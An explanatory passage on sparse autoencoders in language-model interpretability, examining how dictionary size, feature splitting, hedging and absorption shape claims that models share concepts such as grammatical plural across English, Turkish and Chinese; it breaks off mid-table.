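# Feature splitting, absorption and dictionary size in claims about multilingual features

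## What it means to say that a model has a multilingual feature

A multilingual feature is a unit of a language model's internal activity that responds to the same concept in several languages, such as mentions of a particular bridge in both Greek and Korean text. Such features are relevant to whether a multilingual model stores what it learns once for all its languages or separately for each. Researchers usually find them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained on the model's internal states. The SAE's settings affect how many units it finds for a concept and in how many languages each unit responds, so a unit that responds in several languages is not necessarily evidence that the model itself shares the concept across them.

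A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer computes vectors, which are lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called activations. Each layer adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, so the residual stream at a given depth contains the contributions of all the layers before it. Studies of multilingual features often read the residual stream about halfway through the model. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) gives the usual reason in its survey of earlier work, which describes sentences with the same meaning as converging in the middle layers, before the representations specialise toward the output language near the end.

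Reading an activation one number, or neuron, at a time mostly fails because single neurons mix meanings. In a small model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), one neuron fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that fetch web pages) and Korean text. They suggest that the cause is superposition. A space of 512 dimensions has only 512 mutually perpendicular directions but many more that are nearly perpendicular, and a model can represent each concept with one of these. The overlapping directions interfere little as long as few concepts are present at once.

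Another, simpler reason not to expect much from single neurons is that the directions that carry meaning need not line up with individual neurons. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, imagine a system of three numbers that encodes "noun" as (1, 0, 0), "singular" as (0, 1, 0) and "animal" as (0, 0, 1). If nothing nonlinear intervenes, an equivalent system could encode "noun" as (0.5, −3, 2), with matching changes to the other two encodings, and behave identically. Still, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that track the language of a prompt, or the word in question, when the model has to supply antonyms in several languages. But most claims about multilingual features rest on SAEs or closely related methods.

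### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE swaps the neurons for a larger set of units, called latents, and the whole set is its dictionary. Write $\mathbf{x}$ for the activation at one token and $F$ for the number of latents. The encoder sets how strongly each latent $i$ fires:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

ReLU turns negative values into zero, so a latent stays silent unless the activation lines up well enough with its encoder weights $\mathbf{w}_i$. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

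$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the latent's decoder direction, the vector it adds whenever it fires, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. Training adjusts all these weights to minimise the following loss, averaged over many tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2$$

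The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. It is an L1 penalty because it adds up the sizes of the latents' contributions. Without it, a dictionary with more latents than the activation has coordinates could learn nothing useful and just copy those coordinates into its first latents, leaving the rest at zero.

This version of the loss comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The penalty includes the length of $\mathbf{d}_i$ because otherwise training could shrink the $f_i$ and lengthen the decoder vectors to match, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

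A dictionary's size, or width, is the number of latents it contains, $F$, and its L0 is the average number of latents that fire on a token. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, all with an L0 below 300. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Nominal size can overstate how many latents are in use, since about 65% of those in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

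Later designs mostly change how the dictionary achieves sparsity. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ strongest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses L0 directly. A JumpReLU SAE sets a latent to zero when its value falls below a threshold learned for that latent. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) uses JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma models and TopK SAEs for Qwen and Llama, with hundreds of latents active out of tens or hundreds of thousands.

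### Latents and concept directions

The literature uses "feature" for two things, and the ambiguity causes real problems in the multilingual case. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) distinguishes a feature, which is a concept the model operates on, from a latent, which is a learned direction that may encode one. Here, "concept direction" means the direction in the model's activation space that carries a concept, whether or not any latent matches it.

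The method is used in the hope that latents coincide with concept directions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) formalize this by supposing that each activation is a sparse sum of unknown vectors $\mathbf{g}_j$ belonging to the model, and they look for a dictionary in which every $\mathbf{g}_j$ has a close match. But the loss has no term that tests for these matches. It compares $\mathbf{x}$ with $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ and penalizes latent activity, without measuring meaning, language, or what the model later does with a direction. Bricken and colleagues were agnostic about whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though they took the recurrence of similar features in different models as a sign of the former.

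A model can have a concept even when a dictionary has no latent for it. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London when asked, yet Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary.

A latent has both a firing pattern and a decoder direction. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that similarity in one puts no constraint on similarity in the other, even when the dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly. Two latents can have the same decoder direction and never fire on the same token, or always fire together, in fixed proportion, and have perpendicular directions. Suppose one latent fires only on English plural nouns and another only on Turkish ones, and both add the same vector to the reconstruction. A researcher who looks at when they fire will count two language-specific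 latents, while one who compares their decoder directions will count a single direction used in both languages.

### The claim and its three readings

The typical claim of a multilingual feature comes from the work on Claude 3 Sonnet, in which Templeton and colleagues reported that many of the features they found respond to the same concept across languages. Their most explicit check concerned a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. They took the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed any English in parentheses. This latent had a higher average activation than any other on each of the six sentences. They called this a basic check and left further investigation to later work.

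Grammatical plural is a harder case than a bridge, which has a name. English marks the plural with an ending on the noun. Turkish has an ending too (*-ler* or *-lar*) but normally drops it after a number, so "three books" is *üç kitap*, literally "three book". Chinese leaves most nouns unmarked, though it has a suffix, *-men*, used mainly for people. A latent for "plural" might therefore track a grammatical ending or the fact that the text is about more than one thing, which nearly always occur together in English but often don't in Turkish and Chinese.

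There is good evidence that plural latents exist. Solinsky and Pakhomov found latents for English plural nouns in Pythia-70M, a very small model, and removing them from the subject of a sentence made the model produce singular verbs. The corresponding singular latents had less effect, which suggests that the model marks plural and treats singular as the default. The main source of evidence across languages is *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025). They trained SAEs on Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, studied 23 languages, including English, Turkish and Chinese, and found latents that respond to plural nouns across languages.

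The dictionaries were trained on mostly English text, and the one for Llama reconstructs activations more faithfully for English than for Turkish or Chinese. On a scale where 1 means that the model predicts text as well from the reconstruction as from the original activation, and 0 means that it predicts as badly as with the activation set to zero, the dictionary scored 0.93 on English, 0.85 on Turkish and 0.81 on Chinese. Any evidence it provides about Chinese plurals is therefore based on less faithful reconstructions than its evidence about English.

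These comparisons need text with the same meaning in each language. If the English sample came from novels and the Turkish sample from news, a latent that fired on only one of them might be responding to genre. Researchers therefore use parallel corpora, which contain the same sentences translated into many languages. Brinkmann and colleagues drew examples from FLORES-101, which covers 101 languages. Its successor, FLORES-200, covers about 200. Translation keeps the content roughly the same, but the grammar can still differ, as *üç kitap* shows.

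With plural as the example, "the model has a multilingual feature" can mean any of the following:

1. A latent fires on plurals in English, Turkish and Chinese.
2. The dictionary has one latent for plural, and no separate latents for English, Turkish or Chinese plurals.
3. The model represents plural by one direction and uses that direction in all three languages.

Each claim needs more evidence than the one before. Running sentences through the SAE is enough for claim 1. Claim 2 requires a search of the whole dictionary, because it is a claim that something is absent. Claim 3 is about the model, so an inventory of latents cannot settle it alone. Supporting the word "uses" requires evidence that later computation depends on the direction.

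The Golden Gate check establishes claim 1 for one latent and six languages. It weakly supports claim 2, since no Japanese-only latent for the bridge outranked the general one on the Japanese sentence, but a lower-ranked one could also have been active. The check provides no evidence about claim 3.

Published conclusions tend to be worded like claim 3. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes "a shared abstract space where meanings exist". Its evidence is that the same core features for smallness and oppositeness activate when Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in different languages, and that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in this model as in a smaller one. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), which uses a relative of the SAE that spans several layers,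 concludes that multilingual models form shared representations and process equivalent queries through consistent internal circuits. These conclusions may well be right, but it is unclear how much of the evidence for them would hold with a different dictionary.

### When the dictionary changes the answer

A dictionary setting is a confound if changing it changes whether claim 1 or claim 2 holds while the model stays fixed. An invented model can show how this happens. Let $\mathbf{e}$, $\mathbf{t}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ be its directions for English, Turkish and Chinese text, and $\mathbf{p}$ its direction for plural, all orthogonal unit vectors. The activation is $\mathbf{e}$ at a singular English noun and $\mathbf{e} + \mathbf{p}$ at a plural one, and likewise for the other two languages. We also assume that later layers read $\mathbf{p}$ in all three languages, which makes claim 3 true.

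A dictionary of four latents, one each for $\mathbf{e}$, $\mathbf{t}$, $\mathbf{c}$ and $\mathbf{p}$, reconstructs every activation exactly. Its plural latent fires in all three languages and has no per-language variants, so claims 1 and 2 are true as well. A dictionary of six latents can keep $\mathbf{e}$, $\mathbf{t}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ for singular nouns and add one latent for each language's plurals, with decoder directions along $\mathbf{e} + \mathbf{p}$, $\mathbf{t} + \mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{c} + \mathbf{p}$. The reconstruction is still exact, but a plural noun now needs one active latent instead of two, and its L1 penalty drops from $2\lambda$ to $\sqrt{2}\lambda$, about $1.41\lambda$. The six-latent solution therefore has the lower loss. In it, no latent fires on plurals in more than one language, so claims 1 and 2 are now false even though the model has not changed.

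Real activations contain many more than two ingredients, and a real dictionary needs latents for many other things, so the arithmetic shows only that such a reversal is possible. The reversal is a simple case of feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces a general latent with narrower ones. The opposite error is also possible. If the model had three distinct plural directions close together, a dictionary too small to separate them could merge them into one latent, making claims 1 and 2 true even though claim 3 is false. Even at a fixed dictionary size, sparsity can be a confound through feature absorption, in which a general latent does not activate wherever a narrower one already carries its direction. The training text can be a confound too. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that dictionaries trained only on English represent both cross-lingual structure and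 the rarer language-specific structure weakly or not at all.

When discussing what their results mean for safety, Templeton and colleagues listed "messy feature splitting" as one possible source of illusion, but said they had seen no evidence that it had misled them.

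## How dictionary size divides or merges a concept across languages

Bricken and colleagues observed and named feature splitting when they trained dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents on a one-layer model with a fixed sparsity penalty weight. The smallest dictionary had one latent for base64, a code that writes arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. In the middle dictionary, three latents covered the same text. One fired mostly on letters, one mostly on digits, and the third on base64 strings that decode to readable text. The largest dictionary had many more latents for base64.

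The same splitting occurred in Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco latent in a dictionary of 1 million latents, two in one of 4 million and eleven in one of 34 million. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake latents with no counterpart in the smallest. A larger dictionary can therefore add concepts as well as split existing ones, and the two effects are easy to confuse.

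Bricken and colleagues traced the latents for mathematics and physics text through the three dictionary sizes and found that latents at one size both split and merge to form those at the next. These latents therefore do not form a tree in which each narrow latent descends from a single general one. Similarly, a latent for Turkish plurals could descend from both a plural latent and a Turkish latent in a smaller dictionary, and a researcher who traced it only to the plural latent would miss the Turkish one.

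Their closest example to a multilingual latent is a cluster of latents for Arabic script. The main latent in the dictionary of 4,096 fires on Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, which all use the script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent fired. Several other latents fire on the same script. One fires on the prefix *al-*, where the main latent does not. When the tokenizer breaks a character in two, another fires on the first piece and the main latent fires on the last. The cluster therefore divided by spelling and tokenization rather than language, although *al-* is the Arabic definite article and is presumably more common in Arabic than in the other two languages. Even the dictionary of 512 had latents for French and for German, which suggests that the language of a text is a coarse enough property to get a latent in a small dictionary.

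### Are the narrow latents the real ones?

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of features that an unlimited dictionary would return. On this view, the model packs similar features into tight clusters, and a small dictionary covers each cluster with one or two latents that combine several features. Only the finest latents would then be the true features, with more general latents summarizing them. If that is right, a plural latent that fires in English, Turkish and Chinese might combine three separate features, one for each language.

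The rival view is that splitting is a product of training the dictionary. On this view, the model has one direction for plural and another for Turkish, and a dictionary with spare latents uses some of them for the combination. The general latent would then describe the model more accurately, and the per-language latents would be artefacts. Split latents have similar decoder directions, but this doesn't help to decide between the views, because both predict it. The directions would be similar if they were neighbours in a tight cluster, and also if they were combinations that share a component.

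The best evidence for the first view is that narrow latents affect the model's predictions differently. In the one-layer model, a general latent for "the" in mathematical prose raised the probability of words such as "denominator" and "theorem", whereas a narrower one for machine learning text raised "dataset" and "classifier". The base64 latent for digits correctly made another digit less likely, since the tokenizer would have joined two adjacent digits into one token. The model uses these distinctions, but they are weaker evidence for separate latents than they appear, because effects on the output add up almost linearly in a one-layer model, and a direction for "the" and a direction for machine learning could together produce the same predictions.

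Splitting can also continue when there are no more features to find. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes artificial data built from two features. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower total loss (reconstruction error plus sparsity penalty) than the best possible dictionary of two. The review also covers a result from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people receives something. The position of a name in these sentences has two possible values, yet it was distributed over at least ten latents, each firing on a small set of prompts with no apparent theme. It seems unlikely that the model has ten true features for this property.

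*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that dictionary learning inevitably splits hierarchies, such as a general category and its subtypes, because it assumes that every activation is a sparse sum of parts. By this argument, splitting is no evidence that the network lacks the general category.

Together, these results make it unsafe to assume by default that the finest latents are the true ones. They don't show that every split is an artefact, and none of the experiments covered a concept in several languages.

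### Counting concepts and languages

The invented model of one concept in three languages scales up easily. Suppose there are 1,000 concepts and 20 languages, and the activation for concept $i$ in language $j$ is

$$\mathbf{x}_{ij} = \mathbf{c}_i + b\,\mathbf{l}_j$$

where the concept directions $\mathbf{c}_i$ and language directions $\mathbf{l}_j$ all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The number $b$ is the size of the language part relative to the concept part.

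If a model represents 1,000 concepts in each of 20 languages, a dictionary could have one latent for each concept and one for each language, making 1,020 latents with two active at a time. Another dictionary could have one latent for each pair of concept and language, making 20,000 latents with one active at a time. Both reconstruct all 20,000 activations exactly. A count of multilingual latents would give 1,000 for the first dictionary, where every concept latent fires in all 20 languages, and zero for the second, where each latent fires in only one, although both dictionaries describe the same model.

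Suppose a dictionary has to represent 1,000 concepts in 20 languages. It could use 1,020 latents, one for each concept and one for each language, or 20,000 latents, one for each concept in each language. A dictionary of 1,020 latents only has room for the first code. A dictionary of 20,000 could use either, since it could leave the extra latents idle, and which code gives the lower loss depends on the sparsity penalty.

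Real dictionaries will often fall somewhere between. With 5,000 latents, the shared code leaves 3,980 spare, enough to give 199 concepts a separate latent in all 20 languages, or to give all 1,000 concepts a separate latent in three languages with 980 left over. Because training averages the loss over tokens, the spare latents would probably go to frequent concept-language pairs first. The dictionary would then look shared for some concepts and language-specific for others, depending on how often each came up in the training text.

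The geometry of the per-language latents depends on $b$. Take the latents for one concept in two languages, with decoder directions along $\mathbf{c} + b\,\mathbf{l}_1$ and $\mathbf{c} + b\,\mathbf{l}_2$. Their dot product is 1, because only the concept part is common to both, and each has squared length $1 + b^2$. The cosine between them is therefore

$$\cos = \frac{1}{1+b^2}$$

By the same reasoning, two different concepts in the same language have a cosine similarity of $b^2/(1+b^2)$, and a per-language latent has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{1+b^2}$ with the plain concept direction.

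| Language part, $b$ | Same concept, two languages | Same language, two concepts | Per-language latent and plain concept direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.45 |

When $b$ is 0.5, the English and Turkish plural latents are close together, so a researcher comparing decoder directions can easily match them. When $b$ is 2, the Turkish plural latent is much closer to a Turkish past tense latent than to the English plural latent, and a plot of the dictionary would show clusters of languages. Yet the plural component is the same in every row of the table. A low cosine between per-language latents is therefore poor evidence against a shared concept direction, at least until the researcher removes the language-specific component.

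The example also sharpens the dispute about which latents are real. If activations have exactly this form, a description with 20,000 directions contains nothing that the description with 1,020 lacks, and no measurement of reconstruction error can favour either. The dispute gets some content if there is a remainder:

$$\mathbf{x}_{ij} = \mathbf{c}_i + b\,\mathbf{l}_j + \mathbf{r}_{ij}$$

Here $\mathbf{r}_{ij}$ is the remainder specific to one concept in one language, such as how Turkish drops the plural ending after a number. If this remainder is large, the dictionary of 1,020 latents will reconstruct badly however long it trains, and the per-language latents capture information that the parts lack. If it is close to zero, the per-language latents only recombine the parts. How much a per-language latent adds to the parts therefore matters more than whether such a latent exists.

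### When the dictionary is too small

What a small dictionary gains by merging two directions depends on how close they are. Suppose that a model has one plural direction for English and another for Turkish, both of length 1 with a cosine of $c$ between them, and that the dictionary has only one latent to spend on the two. A latent that points midway and fires on both leaves a squared error of $(1-c)/2$ each time. A latent that matches English perfectly and stays silent on Turkish has an average error of 0.5 if the two are equally common. With $c = 0.8$, merging cuts the error from 0.5 to 0.1. With $c = 0.2$ it cuts it only to 0.4, and with perpendicular directions there is no gain at all. (These figures ignore the sparsity penalty and the decoder's constant term.)

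So merging is most likely when the per-language directions are already close. That makes the error harder to define, because two directions with a cosine of 0.8, as in the first row of the table, have a large component in common. Whether the model "really" has one plural or two then depends on which part the later layers use. The merged latent is a fair summary if they use the common component and misleading if they process English and Turkish plurals differently, but it looks the same in both cases.

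A simpler kind of merging also occurs when a latent is broader than the name a researcher gives it. The dictionary of 1 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet had a latent for popular tourist attractions that fires on the Eiffel Tower and the Sistine Chapel as well as the Golden Gate Bridge. Someone who tested that latent only on sentences about the bridge, in six languages, could easily mistake it for a multilingual bridge latent. The concept shared across the languages would be closer to "famous sight". For plurals, a small dictionary might combine grammatical endings and the idea of more than one thing in one latent, which would then fire in Chinese for a different reason than in English.

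Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied what narrow dictionaries do to correlated features. They started with an SAE with one latent and data with two perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the latent matched the first one. When the second occurred only together with the first, the latent also included some of the second, about a quarter as much as of the first, which they call hedging. Hedging gives a lower reconstruction error on average than leaving the second feature out. Raising the sparsity penalty didn't remove it in this case, because including the second feature doesn't make the latent fire more often. When the second feature could also occur alone but was more common alongside the first, a strong enough penalty did remove the hedging.

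Languages mostly exclude each other, since a given word is usually in only one of them. For features that tend not to occur together, Chanin and colleagues found the reverse effect, in which the latent for one feature picked up a *negative* amount of the other. The result above is therefore not direct evidence that narrow dictionaries merge languages. If the reverse effect holds for languages, a latent for English plurals in a narrow dictionary might point slightly away from Turkish plurals, and so look more language-specific than it should. This again assumes perpendicular directions, so it does not contradict the calculation above, where merging helps only when the directions are close.

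Hedging could also make a narrow dictionary understate, rather than exaggerate, how much languages share a concept. Baseball comes up more in English text than in Turkish text, so the concept is correlated with English. A baseball latent in a narrow dictionary might take on part of the English direction and respond more weakly to Turkish sentences about baseball, even if the model's own baseball direction were identical in both languages.

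To measure hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it, alongside a copy without the additions. If the old latents had been carrying pieces of missing features, those pieces should move to the new latents. They measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, beyond what random directions would give. On Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, they tried sizes from 128 to 65,536 latents. Hedging was much worse at 4,096 latents and below, and it never reached zero. In one case they added a single latent, which came to track links to CSS style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most tracked the "rel" attribute, which pages use for such links among other things.

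The experiments used SAEs trained on the Pile, a largely English collection, and did not compare languages. The warning about dictionary size still applies to multilingual features. A researcher who shrinks the dictionary to try to remove per-language splits will get more merging and hedging. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of several sizes together, have the same problem in their small inner levels.

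### What a larger dictionary adds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) developed SAE stitching, a method for measuring how much a larger dictionary splits old latents and how much it finds new concepts. They insert a latent from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and check the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent supplies information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already covered that information and is now adding it twice. They call this a reconstruction latent, and inserting it correctly requires removing the old latents that it duplicates.

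Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so the researchers count a latent as novel if its decoder direction has a cosine similarity below 0.7 with that of every latent in the smaller dictionary. They chose this threshold for GPT-2 small because it predicted fairly well whether the error would fall. For Gemma 2 2B, they had to lower it to 0.4. The GPT-2 experiments used eight dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents.

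Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 (about 43%) were novel compared with the smallest. One of these fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smallest dictionary have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that, overall, about one-third of latents are novel each time the dictionary doubles in size. The other two-thirds represent much the same concepts more sparsely. When Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of equal size, 94% of latents were reconstruction latents, so only about 6% look novel without any change in size.

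In the counting example, a Turkish plural latent has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{1+b^2}$ with the plural latent of a smaller dictionary and $b/\sqrt{1+b^2}$ with that dictionary's Turkish latent. The larger of the two is never below 0.707, its value when $b = 1$. With a threshold of 0.7, stitching would therefore always classify the Turkish plural latent as a reconstruction latent, which is correct because it adds no information. But when $b$ is 2, the cosine is 0.89 with the Turkish latent and 0.45 with the plural latent, which is below the threshold. Stitching would then link the latent to its language and not to its concept, and a search for descendants of the plural latent would miss it.

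Some reconstruction latents did resemble several latents in the smaller dictionary at once, which is what combination would produce. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe any coloured shape with two active at a time, while nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", need only one active. The same arithmetic gives 1,020 against 20,000 on a larger scale.

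To see whether this happens in practice, they trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This meta-SAE reconstructs each latent from a few more basic parts, called meta-latents. It had 2,304 meta-latents for 49,152 latents, and used about four for each latent. The latent for Albert Einstein was split into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. They also showed a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent from five options. It chose correctly 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary small dictionary, as expected if large dictionaries combine what small ones keep separate.

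The same method could be applied to a latent for Turkish plurals. If it decomposed into "Turkish" and "plural", and the English plural latent into "English" and the same "plural", that would be good evidence that the dictionary had divided a concept the model shares across the two languages. But the meta-SAE explained only about 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The unexplained variance might reflect a failure of the meta-SAE, or it might be the remainder $\mathbf{r}_{ij}$, information specific to the combination. The difference matters a great deal for a claim about languages.

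Leask and colleagues conclude that the choice of dictionary size is subjective. No size gives the complete set of indivisible units they had hoped for, because small dictionaries miss features and many latents in large ones are combinations. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that works best for the task. When they tested how well a single latent could predict a known property of a text, the best size varied between datasets with no simple pattern.

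Choosing the dictionary size that works best is sensible for practical work, such as building a classifier. The advice is harder to apply when the task is to find out whether a model shares a concept between languages. There is then no independent standard for which size works best, so a researcher who prefers the size with the most shared latents has decided the answer by choosing the size. The experiments behind this advice covered only two models, and the GPT-2 dictionaries were trained on OpenWebText, which is English, so how often large dictionaries form latents that combine a concept with a language remains open.

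### Nominal and live size

All of this applies only to latents that are in use. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. In their Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, about 2% of latents were dead in the smallest, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which leaves roughly 1.03 million, 2.7 million and 11.7 million live latents. From the smallest dictionary to the largest, nominal size grew 32-fold, but the number of live latents grew only about 11-fold. A graph of sharing against nominal size would make the effect of size look more gradual than it is.

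The number of live latents in a dictionary also predicts which concepts get one. Templeton and colleagues compared how often the names of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods appeared in the training text with whether the dictionary had a latent for each. A latent became more likely than not at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. In a dictionary with a million live latents, a concept that appears about once in a million tokens has a roughly even chance of having a latent.

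If this rule also holds for pairs of concept and language, it gives a rough estimate of when splitting by language should begin. If a concept comes up once in 100,000 tokens in every language and English makes up 80% of the text, the concept appears in English once in 125,000 tokens overall, often enough for a separate English latent in all three dictionaries. For a language with 5% of the text, the figure is once in 2 million, which is enough for the two larger dictionaries but not the smallest. For a language with 0.5%, it is once in 20 million, too rare even for the largest. The concept could then have a separate latent for English and a single latent shared by the rare languages, purely because of how often each language appears in the text.

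This extrapolation is probably generous, because Templeton and colleagues asked whether a concept had any latent at all. A Turkish plural latent would improve the reconstruction less if a general plural latent already captured most of the same information, so the real threshold for splitting may be higher. The reconstruction can also preserve the information without a separate latent, since several broader latents can specify a concept together, as a latent for Turkish and a latent for plural would here.

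The way researchers count dead latents also causes a problem for rare languages. In the example, a sample of ten million tokens would contain 50,000 tokens of the language that makes up 0.5% of the text, and the concept would appear in them about 0.5 times on average. A working latent for the concept in that language could easily count as dead. A researcher studying Turkish should count live latents on a sample with plenty of Turkish and report that number alongside the nominal dictionary size.

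### Evidence from several languages

The studies of splitting in base64 and San Francisco latents, the stitching and meta-SAE experiments, and the measurements of hedging did not compare human languages. Applying their findings to per-language latents is reasonable, because the mechanisms depend on frequency and geometry rather than subject matter, but it is an inference. Fewer results involve several languages, and those are less clear.

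The Arabic cluster shows a script latent dividing by something other than language. In the six-language check of the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, that latent ranked first among the nearly 12 million live latents in the largest of the three dictionaries. So a very large dictionary doesn't necessarily divide every concept by language. This fits the frequency rule, since mentions of the bridge in Greek or Vietnamese must be extremely rare in the training text. A larger dictionary might still divide them.

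*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* comes closest to a direct test of size. It ran 300 sentences in English, Serbian and Russian through Gemma-3-27B, a larger Google model, and recorded which latents fired on the last token of each. It then compared pairs of sentences using the Jaccard index, which is the number of latents that fired on both divided by the number that fired on either. With dictionaries of 16,384 latents, an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase scored 0.39 on average across layers, against 0.13 for unrelated sentences. If 22 latents fire on each sentence, about the average halfway through the model, a score of 0.39 means they share about 12.

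The study then repeated the comparison with dictionaries of 262,000 latents, sixteen times as large. The pattern across layers and the order of the comparisons stayed nearly the same. Changing only the script still altered the active latents least, and changing script, language and wording together still altered them most. But the overlap was lower throughout. The study concludes that its pattern is not an artefact of dictionary size, which seems right, but the amount of overlap does depend on dictionary size. A statement that two languages share a certain fraction of their latents therefore needs to specify the dictionary size.

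With the larger dictionary, overlap fell between languages, which is consistent with shared latents splitting by language, but it also fell between an English sentence and its English paraphrase. The latents may have split by topic or phrasing, which would reduce the overlap between any two sentences that are not identical. To show that size splits concepts by language in particular, overlap would have to fall more between languages than within one language, but the study describes the drop as uniform. It attributes the drop to sparser activation in the larger dictionary, which makes the effect of size hard to separate from that of sparsity.

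## How the sparsity penalty hides a shared concept in some languages

A latent can appear to be shared across languages in one dictionary but not in another of the same size, because the sparsity penalty affects which latents fire as well as how many. The penalty's best-documented effect is feature absorption, in which a narrower latent fires in place of a general one in some of the general latent's cases. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) discovered and named it in *A is for Absorption* while studying the first letter of English words, a much simpler concept than a multilingual one.

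### A latent that skips "short"

The researchers used Gemma-2-2b and Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on it. Their prompts listed a few words with their first letters, then asked for the first letter of a new word. They trained a linear probe on the activations at the new word. A linear probe is a simple classifier, which here looks for one direction that separates words starting with a given letter from the rest. If the probe can identify the letter from an activation, the activation contains that information, regardless of how the SAE represents it.

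In a layer 3 dictionary with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looks like a "starts with S" latent and fires on most tokens that start with S. It doesn't fire on "short", although the model can spell the word and the probe classifies it correctly. Latent 1085 fires instead, as it does on "SHORT" and other variants of the word.

Latent 1085's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of that for latent 6510, the main latent. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly as much of the probe's direction as latent 6510 would have.

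To test whether the model relies on this contribution, Chanin and colleagues ablated the latents one at a time, setting each to zero and measuring how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to the average wrong letter. Ablating latent 1085 had an effect of more than 6, and no other latent came close to 0.5. When they removed the "starts with S" component from latent 1085 and repeated the ablation, the effect disappeared, so the latent for "short" was supplying the letter. A researcher who ablated only latent 6510 on this word would have found no effect, because that latent was already at zero, and could easily have concluded that the model handles "short" differently from other words starting with S.

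### Why the penalty rewards absorption

The cause is easiest to see in artificial data, where the true features are known. Chanin and colleagues built activations from four perpendicular directions of length 1 in a 50-dimensional space. Feature 0 occurred in 25% of the activations and the others in 5% each. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty recovered all four perfectly. The researchers then changed only feature 1, which still occurred in 5% of the activations but now always together with feature 0, just as "short" never occurs without "starts with S".

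The latent for feature 0 kept the correct decoder direction but fired only when feature 1 was absent, so it covered 20% of the activations instead of 25%. The latent for feature 1 fired correctly, but its decoder direction had become the sum of both features. Features 2 and 3 were recovered as cleanly as before.

The sparsity penalty falls as it did in the invented model of plurals, where a single latent along the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1 lowered the L1 penalty from 2 to about 1.41. L0 also falls, from 2 to 1, and the reconstruction is exact with one latent or two.

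Real directions rarely have equal lengths. If the general direction has length 1 and the rest of the activation has length $b$, the L1 penalty is $1+b$ for separate latents and $\sqrt{1+b^2}$ for a combined latent. The L0 penalty is still 2 for separate latents and 1 for a combined latent.

| Length of the rest, $b$ | L1, separate latents | L1, combined latent | Saving | Cosine of combined latent with general direction |
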